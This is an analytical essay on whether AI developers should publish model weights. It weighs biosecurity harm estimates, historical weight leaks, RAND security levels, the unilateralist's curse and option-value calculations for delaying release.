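Governments have begun to build some of these defences. Homeland Security News Wire lists new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes an AI Biosecurity Lab in the United Kingdom with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million more from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will need time to produce useful results, and screening of DNA orders is only as effective as the least careful supplier's checks. A developer that expects better biodefence to make its model safe should therefore plan for that to take years, even if rivals will overtake the model within months.

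### An estimate of the deaths

Few people have quantified this danger. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. This figure is an average over many possible futures, most of which include no attack.

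Greenblatt starts from COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people, and assumes that these models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Those figures give a little over 30,000 deaths a year. To get 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%, or some of the pandemics would have to be much worse than COVID-19, which he considers possible. He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, to include the wider economic damage, which gives a total of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

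Greenblatt calls the estimate very uncertain. It depends heavily on how many people both want to cause a pandemic and have some competence. A commenter on his post pointed out that terrorists already have cheap ways to do great damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt accepted that such people are few, but thought it hard to be confident that none would make a slightly competent attempt. One widely reported attack might also inspire others.

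Greenblatt reached the figure of 100,000 deaths by comparing a world with such open-weight models to one where nobody publishes any and closed models have strong safeguards against this use. The figure is therefore the total for all models of this kind. A developer whose rival had already published an equally capable model would add far fewer deaths.

Despite his estimate, Greenblatt would not campaign against publishing models at this level of ability. He puts the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans at about 30 per cent, and he thinks open weights reduce that risk by helping outside safety research and making the public more aware of what AI can do. He would not campaign for publication either, because the deaths would be a grave harm and the benefit is uncertain. He would weigh the question differently if companies gave researchers better access to closed models,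 which would make open weights less necessary for safety work, or if models could substantially speed up AI research.

Someone who gives less weight to an AI takeover would reach a different conclusion from the same figures. Greenblatt doubts that the other benefits of open weights are worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so his estimate is one of the strongest quantitative arguments for restraint, although he doesn't use it that way.

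### What tests and events have shown so far

In the best direct test of whether models help amateurs in a laboratory, access to the leading models of summer 2025 did not clearly improve novices' success at the work. Active Site, a research organisation, ran the trial with 153 novices in 2025 and published it in 2026. Because the trial assigned access at random, its result is much stronger evidence than a quiz on virology.

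It may not hold for long, however. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models. According to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire, the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so the novices were held back by that as well as by a lack of hands-on skill. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. Open-weight models have also overtaken that summer's leading models on general tests. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 147, and Kimi K2.6, published a year later, scores 152. The trial therefore gives little information about the open-weight models of late 2026.

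In July 2026 Buytaert wrote that he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model making catastrophic harm much easier, though he thought it was "just a matter of time". Later evidence suggests that point is closer but doesn't show that it has been reached. RAND tested several open-weight models in biology and found them quite comparable to the best closed ones. Removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. But Guerra stressed that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack, and that nobody can readily test the whole path. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in September 2026, treats such an attack as credible but not something that has already happened.

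The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence of safety. If the added chance of a pandemic were 1 in 300 a year, as Greenblatt's total implies, there would still be about a 97% chance of no additional pandemic in ten years. A year without an increase in common harms such as fraud or hacking would be informative, but to judge the risk of rare catastrophes, people have to rely on tests and on reasoning about what an attacker would need.

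### GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse, but no one has publicly traced the harms it feared to the model on any significant scale. The model's writing was unreliable, and anyone spreading propaganda still had to find an audience. Much better text generators soon replaced it, so hardly anyone would now choose it for fraud.

By contrast, Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator published in 2022, has remained a concern for years. Researchers at Stanford University and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images online and gets them removed, reported that offenders were using Stable Diffusion models to make sexual images of children. The original host took version 1.5 down in 2024, but copies remained in use, and people have continued to link the model to such images.

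Stable Diffusion 1.5 is still harmful, even though image generators have improved greatly since 2022. Providers of the best hosted generators try to block abusive images, so offenders have little reason to move to them. The old model is also good enough for their purpose. People have fine-tuned it in many ways, and it runs on an ordinary computer. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* notes that some leading image models can run even on an iPhone. It concludes that people will keep misusing released models even if future ones have robust safeguards, and that acting against specially adapted models and the images themselves is more feasible than stopping the original model from spreading.

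Nothing like a software update can protect the victims of these images. Better detection can keep some of the images off large websites, but an offender can still make them at home. If an old model is good enough for the crime, better models will not make it obsolete. A developer can therefore use the contrast with GPT-2 to ask whether attackers would ever need a better model than the one it is considering publishing.

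Most releases probably fall between these two extreme cases. We can also infer little about much more capable language models from a harmless outcome for GPT-2, or about text-only models from Stable Diffusion's record.

### How much the duration matters

A simple calculation shows how strongly the total harm depends on the rate at which danger fades. Let a release cause harm at a yearly rate of *h* at first, and let that rate halve every *T* years. After *t* years the rate is h × 2^(−t/T). Adding up the harm over all future years gives:

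total harm = h × T / ln 2

The natural logarithm of 2, written ln 2, is about 0.69. As an example with invented numbers, suppose *h* is 20 units a year. The total is about 14 units if the rate halves every six months and about 144 units if it halves every five years.

| | Halves every six months | Halves every five years |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the first year | 11 | 19 |
| Harm over all years | 14 | 144 |

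Total harm differs by a factor of ten between the two cases, but first-year harm differs by less than a factor of two. A developer that watches for misuse during that year could easily mistake one case for the other, especially if the initial rate is also uncertain.

The formula also assumes that the harm keeps falling towards zero. Suppose instead that it starts at 20 units a year and falls quickly, but never below 2, because a small group of offenders keeps using the model. If the part that fades has a half-life of six months, the total over 20 years is about 53 units, and 40 of those come from the 2 units a year that persist. Stable Diffusion 1.5 may follow a pattern like this. The formula also underestimates the harm if later fine-tuning makes a model more dangerous before defences catch up.

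The right half-life to use in the formula depends on whether it measures the marginal risk of one release or the total danger from models of that kind. Rivals may halve the marginal risk within six months, while the total danger takes five years to halve because defences improve slowly. A developer deciding about one model should use the shorter half-life, provided that rivals would publish something equivalent, while a government deciding for all developers should use the longer one. Ten releases that each add 14 units of harm cause about as much in total as one release whose danger takes five years to halve.

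## The chance that withheld weights get out anyway

A developer that withholds a model can change its mind only while the weights stay secret. A leak, in which weights leave their holder's control against its will, ends that choice as completely as publication does. It can also leave the developer worse off than a planned release would, because a leaked model comes without the release's final safety tests, documentation and licence. Anyone who relies on the asymmetry claim therefore needs some idea of how likely a leak is while the model is withheld, and of who would obtain the weights.

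### Models that have leaked

NovelAI, a company that sells AI story writing and image generation, launched an anime image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later, intruders broke into its code repositories, and the model's weights were soon circulating as a torrent. Because NovelAI had built the model on Stable Diffusion, which was already public, hobbyists almost immediately had software that could run it. They also mixed the leaked weights into other image models. NovelAI lost exclusive use of its product, but nobody has publicly traced a serious crime to the leaked weights. Doing so would be hard, since an image from a blended model doesn't show what each source model contributed.

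Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the files on the message board 4chan. Nobody has publicly identified the source, though the files presumably came from someone whose application Meta had approved. One user proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page for the model.

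Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face and GitHub, and GitHub removed a popular tool for downloading the files, but the torrent kept working. Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smaller LLaMA models on an ordinary laptop. In June, two US senators warned Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in a letter that the leaked model could be used for fraud, malware and harassment. Six weeks later Meta published the model's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. It is unclear whether the leak pushed Meta towards openness. Nobody has publicly traced a major harm to the leaked files, and most people who wanted to misuse a Llama model could soon get better versions.

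In late January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Users noticed that it answered much like Mistral's hosted models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. He suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral but did not demand the model's removal. Other users built new versions from it. No serious harm is publicly known to have followed this leak either.

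*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reports on LLaMA and the Mistral model as evidence that at least one leading model, and perhaps two, had leaked irreversibly. Both developers had given the weights to outsiders before the leaks. NovelAI's weights also leaked, although it had not shared them, but it was a small company. These leaks are good evidence that weights escape quickly when many people can copy them, but weaker evidence about a model kept in the data centres of a large company with a large security team.

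### No confirmed theft of a leading closed model

As of December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a theft of the weights of a leading closed model, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The nearest report concerns Fireworks AI, which runs and adapts AI models for more than 10,000 customers. According to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, intruders got into customer accounts around the beginning of October 2026 and in some cases reached partially created AI models. This does not prove that they copied the models, and UNN gives no indication that any of them was a leading one. But the case shows that a developer's weights may also be at risk on a supplier's machines.

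The absence of publicly known leaks makes a very high leak rate unlikely, but the record is too short to distinguish a 2 per cent annual risk from a 10 per cent one. OpenAI has kept its leading language models private since 2020, and Google and Anthropic have offered hosted models to the public since 2023, which adds up to about 14 developer-years. If each developer had a 10 per cent chance a year of a leak that became public, the chance of seeing none would still be 23 per cent (0.9^14). Even at 19 per cent a year, that chance would be about 5 per cent.

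The record is also poor evidence about thefts that stay secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If one such theft in ten came to light and five had happened, there would be a 59 per cent chance that the public had heard of none of them.

### Hosted access, source code and distillation

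News reports often use the word "leak" for incidents in which nobody obtained any weights. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had used Claude Mythos Preview without permission since the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They were using the hosted model and still had access when the story appeared, but they would have nothing to run once Anthropic closed that access, because they did not have the weights.

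David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, concluded that if a random online group had got in, China must have done so already, but this was a guess and he offered no evidence for it. He observed, more usefully, that although Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 companies, thousands of people inside them probably had access, which made some unauthorised use very likely. Sharing a hosted model with more partners increases the risk of misuse, but the developer can still stop it. The developer loses that ability if it gives partners the weights, as Mistral did.

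Stealing source code or research notes is different from stealing weights. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. Such information can help a rival train its own model, but the rival still needs the data, the chips and the time, while someone with finished weights needs only machines to run them. RAND cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4 and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

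Research ideas are harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a short conversation can pass one on. A company may therefore protect its weights well and still lose much of what a competitor would need to catch up.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, also works without access to the weights. It copies part of a model's ability, and the original developer can't recall the copy. The developer can watch for suspicious accounts and close them, but anyone who buys access to the model still sees the outputs that distillation needs. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a post of 30 September 2026 about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. A month later, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the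 security company Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's service that might have made distilling a rival model cheaper.

Distillation is one of the ways open models catch up with closed ones, so it belongs with the open-weight lag in any estimate of the risk. Also counting it as a leak would count the same loss twice.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND based its report on interviews with more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

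| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Organised criminals, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
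| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states |

Level 2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. LLaMA and the Mistral model apparently leaked through people who had legitimate access, so a developer would have needed at least level 3 measures to prevent those leaks. At level 3, staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Each further level is more expensive and less convenient. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5, where the weights are kept on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users.

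In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve level 5. The experts agreed closely about the lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought the measures for level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 paper, offers a first revision of detailed requirements for level 5, so the engineering is still at an early stage.

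The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that laboratories do not publish a RAND level for themselves. The speaker also says that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own computers, including laptops, but expected this to become rarer. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger security for Claude Opus 4 to protect against criminals and other non-state groups, and stated that it did not cover the most sophisticated state attackers. That description is closest to level 3, but it is the company's own account of its intentions, not an outside measurement.

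Several reports in October and November 2026 gave outsiders a rare view of security inside AI companies. Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral did not reach source code or weights.

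In July, three researchers from another firm, Hacktron AI, entered OpenAI's systems in less than 72 hours and spent under $3,000 on AI services, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). They reached the company's main code repository, which OpenAI says holds no weights. On 13 October, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

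The incidents show that ordinary business systems are easy to enter, but not how hard it would have been to get from there to the weights. Infobae concludes that each laboratory guards its models closely but handles salaries and meetings with ordinary business software. It says the protection around the models held, but there is no public evidence that anyone in these cases tried to reach the weights. Cathedral says that it kept its access to a minimum. It also sells AI security to the US government, so it gains from an alarming result, and a week after the story broke OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help to test its defences.

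The Reuters story's account of OpenAI's security habits is more worrying. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that staff had warned for years that its controls were lax, and that some had concluded management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories. One of Reuters' sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. Complaints from former staff may be one-sided, but a reassignment that large suggests OpenAI also thought it had a lot to fix.

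RAND's estimates of what each kind of attacker can do date from 2024, before small teams could use AI agents this way. If such agents now let a criminal group do what used to require a state, a laboratory at level 3 is less secure than when RAND defined that level, unless it uses the same tools to find its own weaknesses first.

### How a leak shortens the wait

Suppose that withheld weights have the same chance *p* of leaking each year. The chance that they are still secret after *t* years is then (1 − p)^t. If *p* is 10 per cent, the chance that they are still secret after three years is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent. The last column of the table gives the average time the weights stay secret if a developer plans to withhold them for three years and the risk is spread evenly over each year.

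| Yearly leak chance | Still secret after one year | Still secret after three years | Average secrecy in a three-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 94% | 2.9 years |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 2.8 years |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 2.6 years |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 2.2 years |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 1.8 years |

Even with a 27 per cent chance of a leak over 3 years, a developer that plans to withhold weights for that long gets 2.6 years of delay on average, because many leaks come late. The yearly chance of a leak would have to reach about 41 per cent before the developer lost half of the planned delay on average.

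Other routes to the same ability may matter more than leaks. In Commey's baseline, well-equipped attackers find a substitute by any route at a rate of 0.95 a year. A 10 per cent yearly chance of a leak corresponds to a rate of about 0.105, a ninth of that total. If Commey's assumption is roughly right, perfectly securing the weights would delay these attackers only slightly longer.

A constant *p* is a simplification. The risk falls if security improves, and it rises as more staff and partners gain access, or as a model becomes valuable enough to interest a foreign government. It also continues after the product is retired, because a developer that may want to publish the weights later has to keep them, and someone could steal them. At 10 per cent a year, only 35 per cent of models would remain secret for a decade. Old weights are usually worth less to a thief, so their yearly risk is probably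 lower if the company guards them as carefully as its current models.

### A secret theft and a public leak

Supporters of openness argue that if the weights will probably leak anyway, withholding them keeps the model from defenders, who object to using stolen files, but not from attackers. Supporters of restraint reply that a leak may reach only a few people, that it comes later than publication would have, and that a developer with poor security should improve it. Which argument is stronger depends mainly on who has the leaked weights.

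A state that secretly steals a model's weights has good reason to keep them to itself, because the model is worth more to it if its rivals and its own criminals lack it. Someone planning fraud, or an amateur interested in biological weapons, is no closer to having the model than before the theft. Publishing the weights in response would give all of those people access too. Withholding the weights after such a theft therefore still provides most of its protection against dangers that come from large numbers of ordinary users or from rare individuals.

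Continuing to withhold the weights does much less against a state that has stolen them. If the main worry is espionage or an attack on power grids, the most capable attacker now has the model without safeguards. The argument for openness is strongest here, because the defenders of those grids need comparable capabilities. They may not need the weights, though. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave some of its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, and that in the following months other companies published open-weight models that were a few months behind the frontier. Hosted access of this kind lets defenders use the capabilities without making them available to everyone, though Hugging Face's case shows that it doesn't suit every defender.

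The bigger problem with a secret theft is that the developer may never find out. It will go on believing that it can still choose whether to release the weights, and may plan its defences for a world in which nobody else has the model. A government that steals a model can also lose it, as the US National Security Agency lost some of its hacking tools. An unknown group published them in April 2017, and a month later attackers used one in the WannaCry ransomware, which RAND says infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Microsoft had issued a fix two months before the attack, but many owners had not installed it. The developer of a stolen model would get no warning of such a leak.

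After a public leak, copies spread as they do after a planned release, and continuing to withhold the weights loses most of its value. Criminals and hobbyists can use the file immediately, but a hospital or bank probably won't use it without a licence or assurance that the copy is genuine. Supporters of openness describe this situation, and they are largely right about it. The developer can fix it by publishing a verified copy with a proper licence, which helps lawful users a great deal and adds little for attackers who already have the weights.

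But a developer can do that on the day of the leak. This is a reason to prepare a release in case one becomes necessary, but not in itself a reason to publish beforehand. The delay before a leak may be useful, though its length varies widely. NovelAI's model stayed private for three days after launch and LLaMA for a week, which was too short for anyone to build defences. A delay of two years could give far more people time to prepare.

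A model's size also affects how well a leak can be contained. The NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal measures such as takedown requests more effective against them. A leaked model that needs a rack of expensive processors would reach fewer people at first than LLaMA did. The developer's lawyers could also write to most of the companies able to run it at scale, though a small group could still rent the machines.

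Withholding weights does little for a developer that is careless with them. If it shares them with hundreds of partners and expects a public leak within weeks, it barely delays publication and loses control over how the model becomes public. It would do better to tighten its security, or to treat the model as published from the start and judge it by the standard for published models.

### When one holder can decide for all

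The arithmetic so far covers one developer and its own weights, but several developers often have models of about the same ability. Any one of them can make that ability public, even if all the others withhold their weights. This is a second asymmetry, and it makes the first, that publication can't be undone, more serious because one developer's mistake becomes permanent for everyone.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this situation in their 2016 paper *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, a group of scientists has accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences, but it might also help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference,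 and soon the details are widely known.

Nobody in the example is malicious, but each scientist's estimate of the value of publishing contains some error. The discovery comes out if even one estimate is positive, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic scientist. The larger the group, the further that scientist's estimate is likely to be above the true value. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's worth.

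Suppose five developers hold equivalent models whose weights would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging this and publishing. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, so the chance of a release is 41 per cent. With ten developers, it rises to 65 per cent. To bring the five developers' combined risk down to 10 per cent, each would have to cut its chance of error to about 2 per cent.

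The opposite error, wrongly withholding weights, has little effect because another developer can still publish. No one can undo an overly optimistic decision to publish. If publishing would do more good than harm, and each of the five developers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly withholding, the chance that all five withhold is 1 in 100,000.

GPT-2 provides a small real example. Connor Leahy decided to keep his replica of the model private, but this made little difference to anyone who wanted one after students at Brown University published theirs. The release seems to have done no great harm, so the students may well have judged correctly, but their decision would have undercut Leahy's even if they had been wrong.

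Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which someone able to act alone should give weight to others in the same position having chosen not to. They can do this by discussing their evidence with the others, accepting a joint decision, or privately asking why they alone want to go ahead. A developer that is the most eager to publish a borderline model should take that as some evidence that it has underestimated the danger.

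The advice has limits. Developers that rely on the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, so five judgements may be little more reliable than one. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the chance of a release would stay at 10 per cent. The lone dissenter may also know something the others don't, and a company that sells hosted access has a commercial reason to advise a competitor against giving its model away. Conformity works best when developers share evidence and gain little from each other withholding weights, conditions that the AI industry doesn't meet very well.

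Some developers hold back without an agreement. In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had deliberately made its open-weight model K3.1 Pro less capable at offensive cyber tasks than it could have. In a passage quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that it will raise the level gradually. This is more flexible than keeping a whole model private, and it comes from a company whose business depends on openness. But it delays attackers only until another developer publishes a model with the ability Moonshot held back.

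The same problem appears in reverse when any one party can block a release. If a government required five agencies to approve each publication, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, they would stop 41 per cent of the releases that ought to go ahead. Requiring majority agreement would usually be better than giving every agency a veto, because vetoes meant to correct a bias towards release can easily create a bias against it.

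Leaks make restraint more likely to fail, because it fails if any developer with the model either wrongly decides to publish or loses its weights. Suppose one developer withholds its model and keeps it secure, but four rivals have equivalent models. If each rival has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish during the year and an independent 10 per cent chance of a leak, and every leak becomes public, the chance that the ability stays out of public reach all year is only 43 per cent (0.81^4).

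## Publishing now against waiting: a worked calculation

Leaks, rival releases, lost research and fading danger all affect what a developer gains by waiting, but comparing them requires a common scale. Economists developed one in the 1970s for decisions about forests and roads. Their method quantifies option value, which a developer can compare with the losses from a delay.

### Why a good bet may be worth postponing

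Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between developing land and preserving it. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, recounts their example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can preserve or open to clear-cut logging. Logging is effectively irreversible, but the authorities can still log a preserved forest next year. Arrow and Fisher argued that if the authorities don't yet know what the forest is worth, they should reduce the expected benefit of logging by the value of the options it destroys.

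In the same year, Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) analysed a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Averaging leaves out the value of waiting to learn whether the case is good or bad and then acting accordingly.

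Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* applied similar reasoning to business. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out a basic version. A firm can build a factory that makes one widget per period forever, at a cost it cannot recover. The price of widgets will rise or fall next period and then stay at the new level. Building now may be profitable on average, but a firm that waits can decide not to build if the price falls. The opportunity to build resembles a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, and the firm uses up the option when it builds.

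An irreversible act can therefore be worth postponing even when its expected value is positive. The firm has to compare building now with both building later, when it has better information, and never building. Under the rule in Bernanke's (1980) *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, the firm should invest only when delay would cost it more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

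Fisher, whom Sunstein quotes, later named three conditions for this extra value: the costs and benefits are uncertain, the uncertainty is likely to shrink with time, and at least one choice is irreversible.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has a model ready to publish. The figures here are invented, and benefits and harms are in the same unit, which could be hundreds of millions of dollars. Publication would bring benefits of 4 in the first year and 10 in total over all later years. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it would also cause harm of 100 beyond what people could do with other models. A year of testing will settle whether the model is dangerous.

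Publishing now is worth:

4 + 10 − (0.10 × 100) = 4

Never publishing is worth 0, so a developer that had to decide now or never should publish. But it can also wait a year and publish only if the model turns out to be safe, which is worth:

0.90 × 10 = 9

Waiting gives up the first year's benefit of 4 and the later benefits of a dangerous model, which are worth 1 on average (10 per cent of 10). It avoids an expected harm of 10, so the developer is better off by 5.

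The result depends on publication being final. If the developer could recall the weights, it would do best to publish at once and recall them after a year if they proved dangerous. That would be worth 4 + 9 = 13, less any harm during the first year. The provider of a hosted model is closer to this position, although hosted access lacks some of the benefits of published weights.

Economists measure option value in two ways, which give different answers here. Arrow and Fisher's measure, often called quasi-option value, is what learning is worth to a developer that has decided to wait. Publishing in a year would be worth 10 − 10 = 0 without learning and is worth 9 with it, so the quasi-option value is 9. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is how much the developer gains from being able to postpone, which is 9 − 4 = 5.

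Fisher argued that the two concepts are equivalent, but Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that they differ. Confusing them can lead to a wrong decision. Suppose waiting would also cause a lasting loss of 7. A developer that compared this loss with the option value of 9 would wait and end up with 2 instead of the 4 it could have had by publishing.

### When publishing now wins

The example favours waiting because it assumes that everything goes well during the year. The table relaxes one assumption at a time.

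| What changes | Value of waiting | Publishing now wins if |
|---|---|---|
| Testing settles the question only with chance *s* | 9 × *s* | *s* is below 44% |
| The developer later publishes a safe model only with chance *r* | 9 × *r* | *r* is below 44% |
| Waiting causes a lasting loss of *L* | 9 − *L* | *L* is above 5 |
| The weights leak during the wait with chance *p* | 9 − 19 × *p* | *p* is above 26% |
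| A rival publishes an equivalent model at the end of the year with chance *m* | 9 − 9 × *m* | *m* is above 56% |

**Learning.** If the tests are inconclusive, publishing still carries a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 100. It is then worth 10 − 10 = 0, the same as withholding, so the developer has gained nothing by waiting a year. Waiting is therefore worth only 9 × *s*.

Real tests can also be wrong. Suppose they catch a share *c* of dangerous models and wrongly flag a share *f* of safe ones, and the developer publishes whenever its model passes. Waiting is then worth 9 × (*c* − *f*). If a test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and flags 20 per cent of safe ones, waiting is worth 5.4, which is still better than publishing now. If it catches only 60 per cent of dangerous models and still flags 20 per cent of safe ones, waiting is worth 3.6, and publishing now is better.

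A faster test would make waiting much more valuable. If the developer could learn the truth in six months, and the first year's benefit were spread evenly over the year, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8.

**Later release.** A developer that finds its model safe but still keeps it private gets none of the benefit of 10. If the chance of later release is three in eight, the rate among models that OpenAI, Meta and xAI withheld, waiting is worth about 3.4. If the chance is three in five, the rate among models that a developer had said it would publish, waiting is worth 5.4. A public commitment to publish may therefore be useful.

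Uncertain learning and uncertain release also multiply. If the two chances are equal, each must be above two-thirds for waiting to win.

The first year's benefit of 4 already includes research and defensive work that would have happened sooner. *L* therefore covers only lasting losses, which continue after the release, such as an experiment that nobody can repeat or a customer who can no longer afford to leave a closed provider. Counting a year of delayed research in both the benefit and *L* makes waiting look worse than it is.

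**Leaks.** The formula in the table rests on the pessimistic assumption that a leak brings the full expected harm of 10 and no benefit. Waiting is then worth 9 if the weights stay secret and −10 if they leak, or 9 − 19 × *p* on average, where *p* is the chance of a leak. If that chance is 10 per cent, waiting is still worth 7.1.

A developer can reduce the damage from a public leak by immediately publishing a verified copy with a licence. If this recovers all the later benefits, a leak is worth 10 − 10 = 0 instead of −10, and the threshold rises from 26 to 56 per cent. After a secret theft by a state, the developer continues its tests and can still publish a safe model. Even if the state would use a dangerous model to do the full harm of 100, waiting is worth 9 − 10 × *p*, and publishing now is better only if the theft is more likely than not. If the state would do less than half of that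 harm, waiting is better even when the theft is certain.

If a rival publishes an equally dangerous model, the same harm and later benefits follow whatever the first developer does. In cybersecurity, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about half a year. A developer whose model leads in cybersecurity may therefore pass the 56 per cent threshold well before a one-year wait ends, so it has more reason to wait a few months for intensive testing than to wait a full year.

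Several small weaknesses can add up to a large one. Suppose that learning succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the developer publishes a safe model 80 per cent of the time, the lasting loss is 1 and the chance of a leak is 5 per cent. None of these comes near its own threshold. Together they reduce the value of waiting to 3.97, slightly less than publishing now:

0.95 × (9 × 0.8 × 0.8) − (0.05 × 10) − 1 = 3.97

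### A harm that fades

The harm of 100 is a total over all future years. For a given starting rate, that total is proportional to the danger's half-life. Suppose the original 100 came from a danger that halves every five years.

| Danger halves every | Total harm of a dangerous model | Publishing now | Waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 100 | 4 | 9 |
| 2.5 years | 50 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 year | 20 | 12 | 9 |
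| 6 months | 10 | 13 | 9 |

Publishing now is the better choice if the half-life is below two and a half years. Waiting is worth 9 whatever the size of the harm, because the developer avoids it, so a smaller harm strengthens the case for publishing. Supporters of openness can therefore accept that publication cannot be undone and still argue that the danger will pass too quickly to justify the delay.

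In the table, the danger starts to fade on the day of release. Some dangers fade whether or not the model is released, for example because hospitals are replacing vulnerable equipment. Suppose that publishing a dangerous model today would cause harm of 100, but that better defences will halve this figure within a year. Publishing in a year without having learned anything is then worth 10 − 5 = 5, which is better than publishing now. Waiting can therefore be better even if testing is useless, provided that the defences arrive. Seger and colleagues relied partly on this possibility.

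### Irreversible losses on both sides

Climate economists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Greenhouse gases can stay in the atmosphere for centuries, but the money a power company spends on reducing them is also gone for good. Kolstad (1996) explains in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* that a society still learning about the damage has two conflicting reasons for caution. It may want to emit less now in case the damage is permanent, but also to invest less in pollution control now in case the equipment is wasted.

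Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes the damage that early action prevents as a "sunk benefit", the counterpart of a sunk cost. Sunk benefits are a reason to adopt a policy sooner, while sunk costs are a reason to delay it. Pindyck reports Kolstad's earlier result that if a policy has no sunk costs, society should emit less at first the faster it expects to learn, but that if part of the cost is sunk, uncertainty may raise or lower early emissions.

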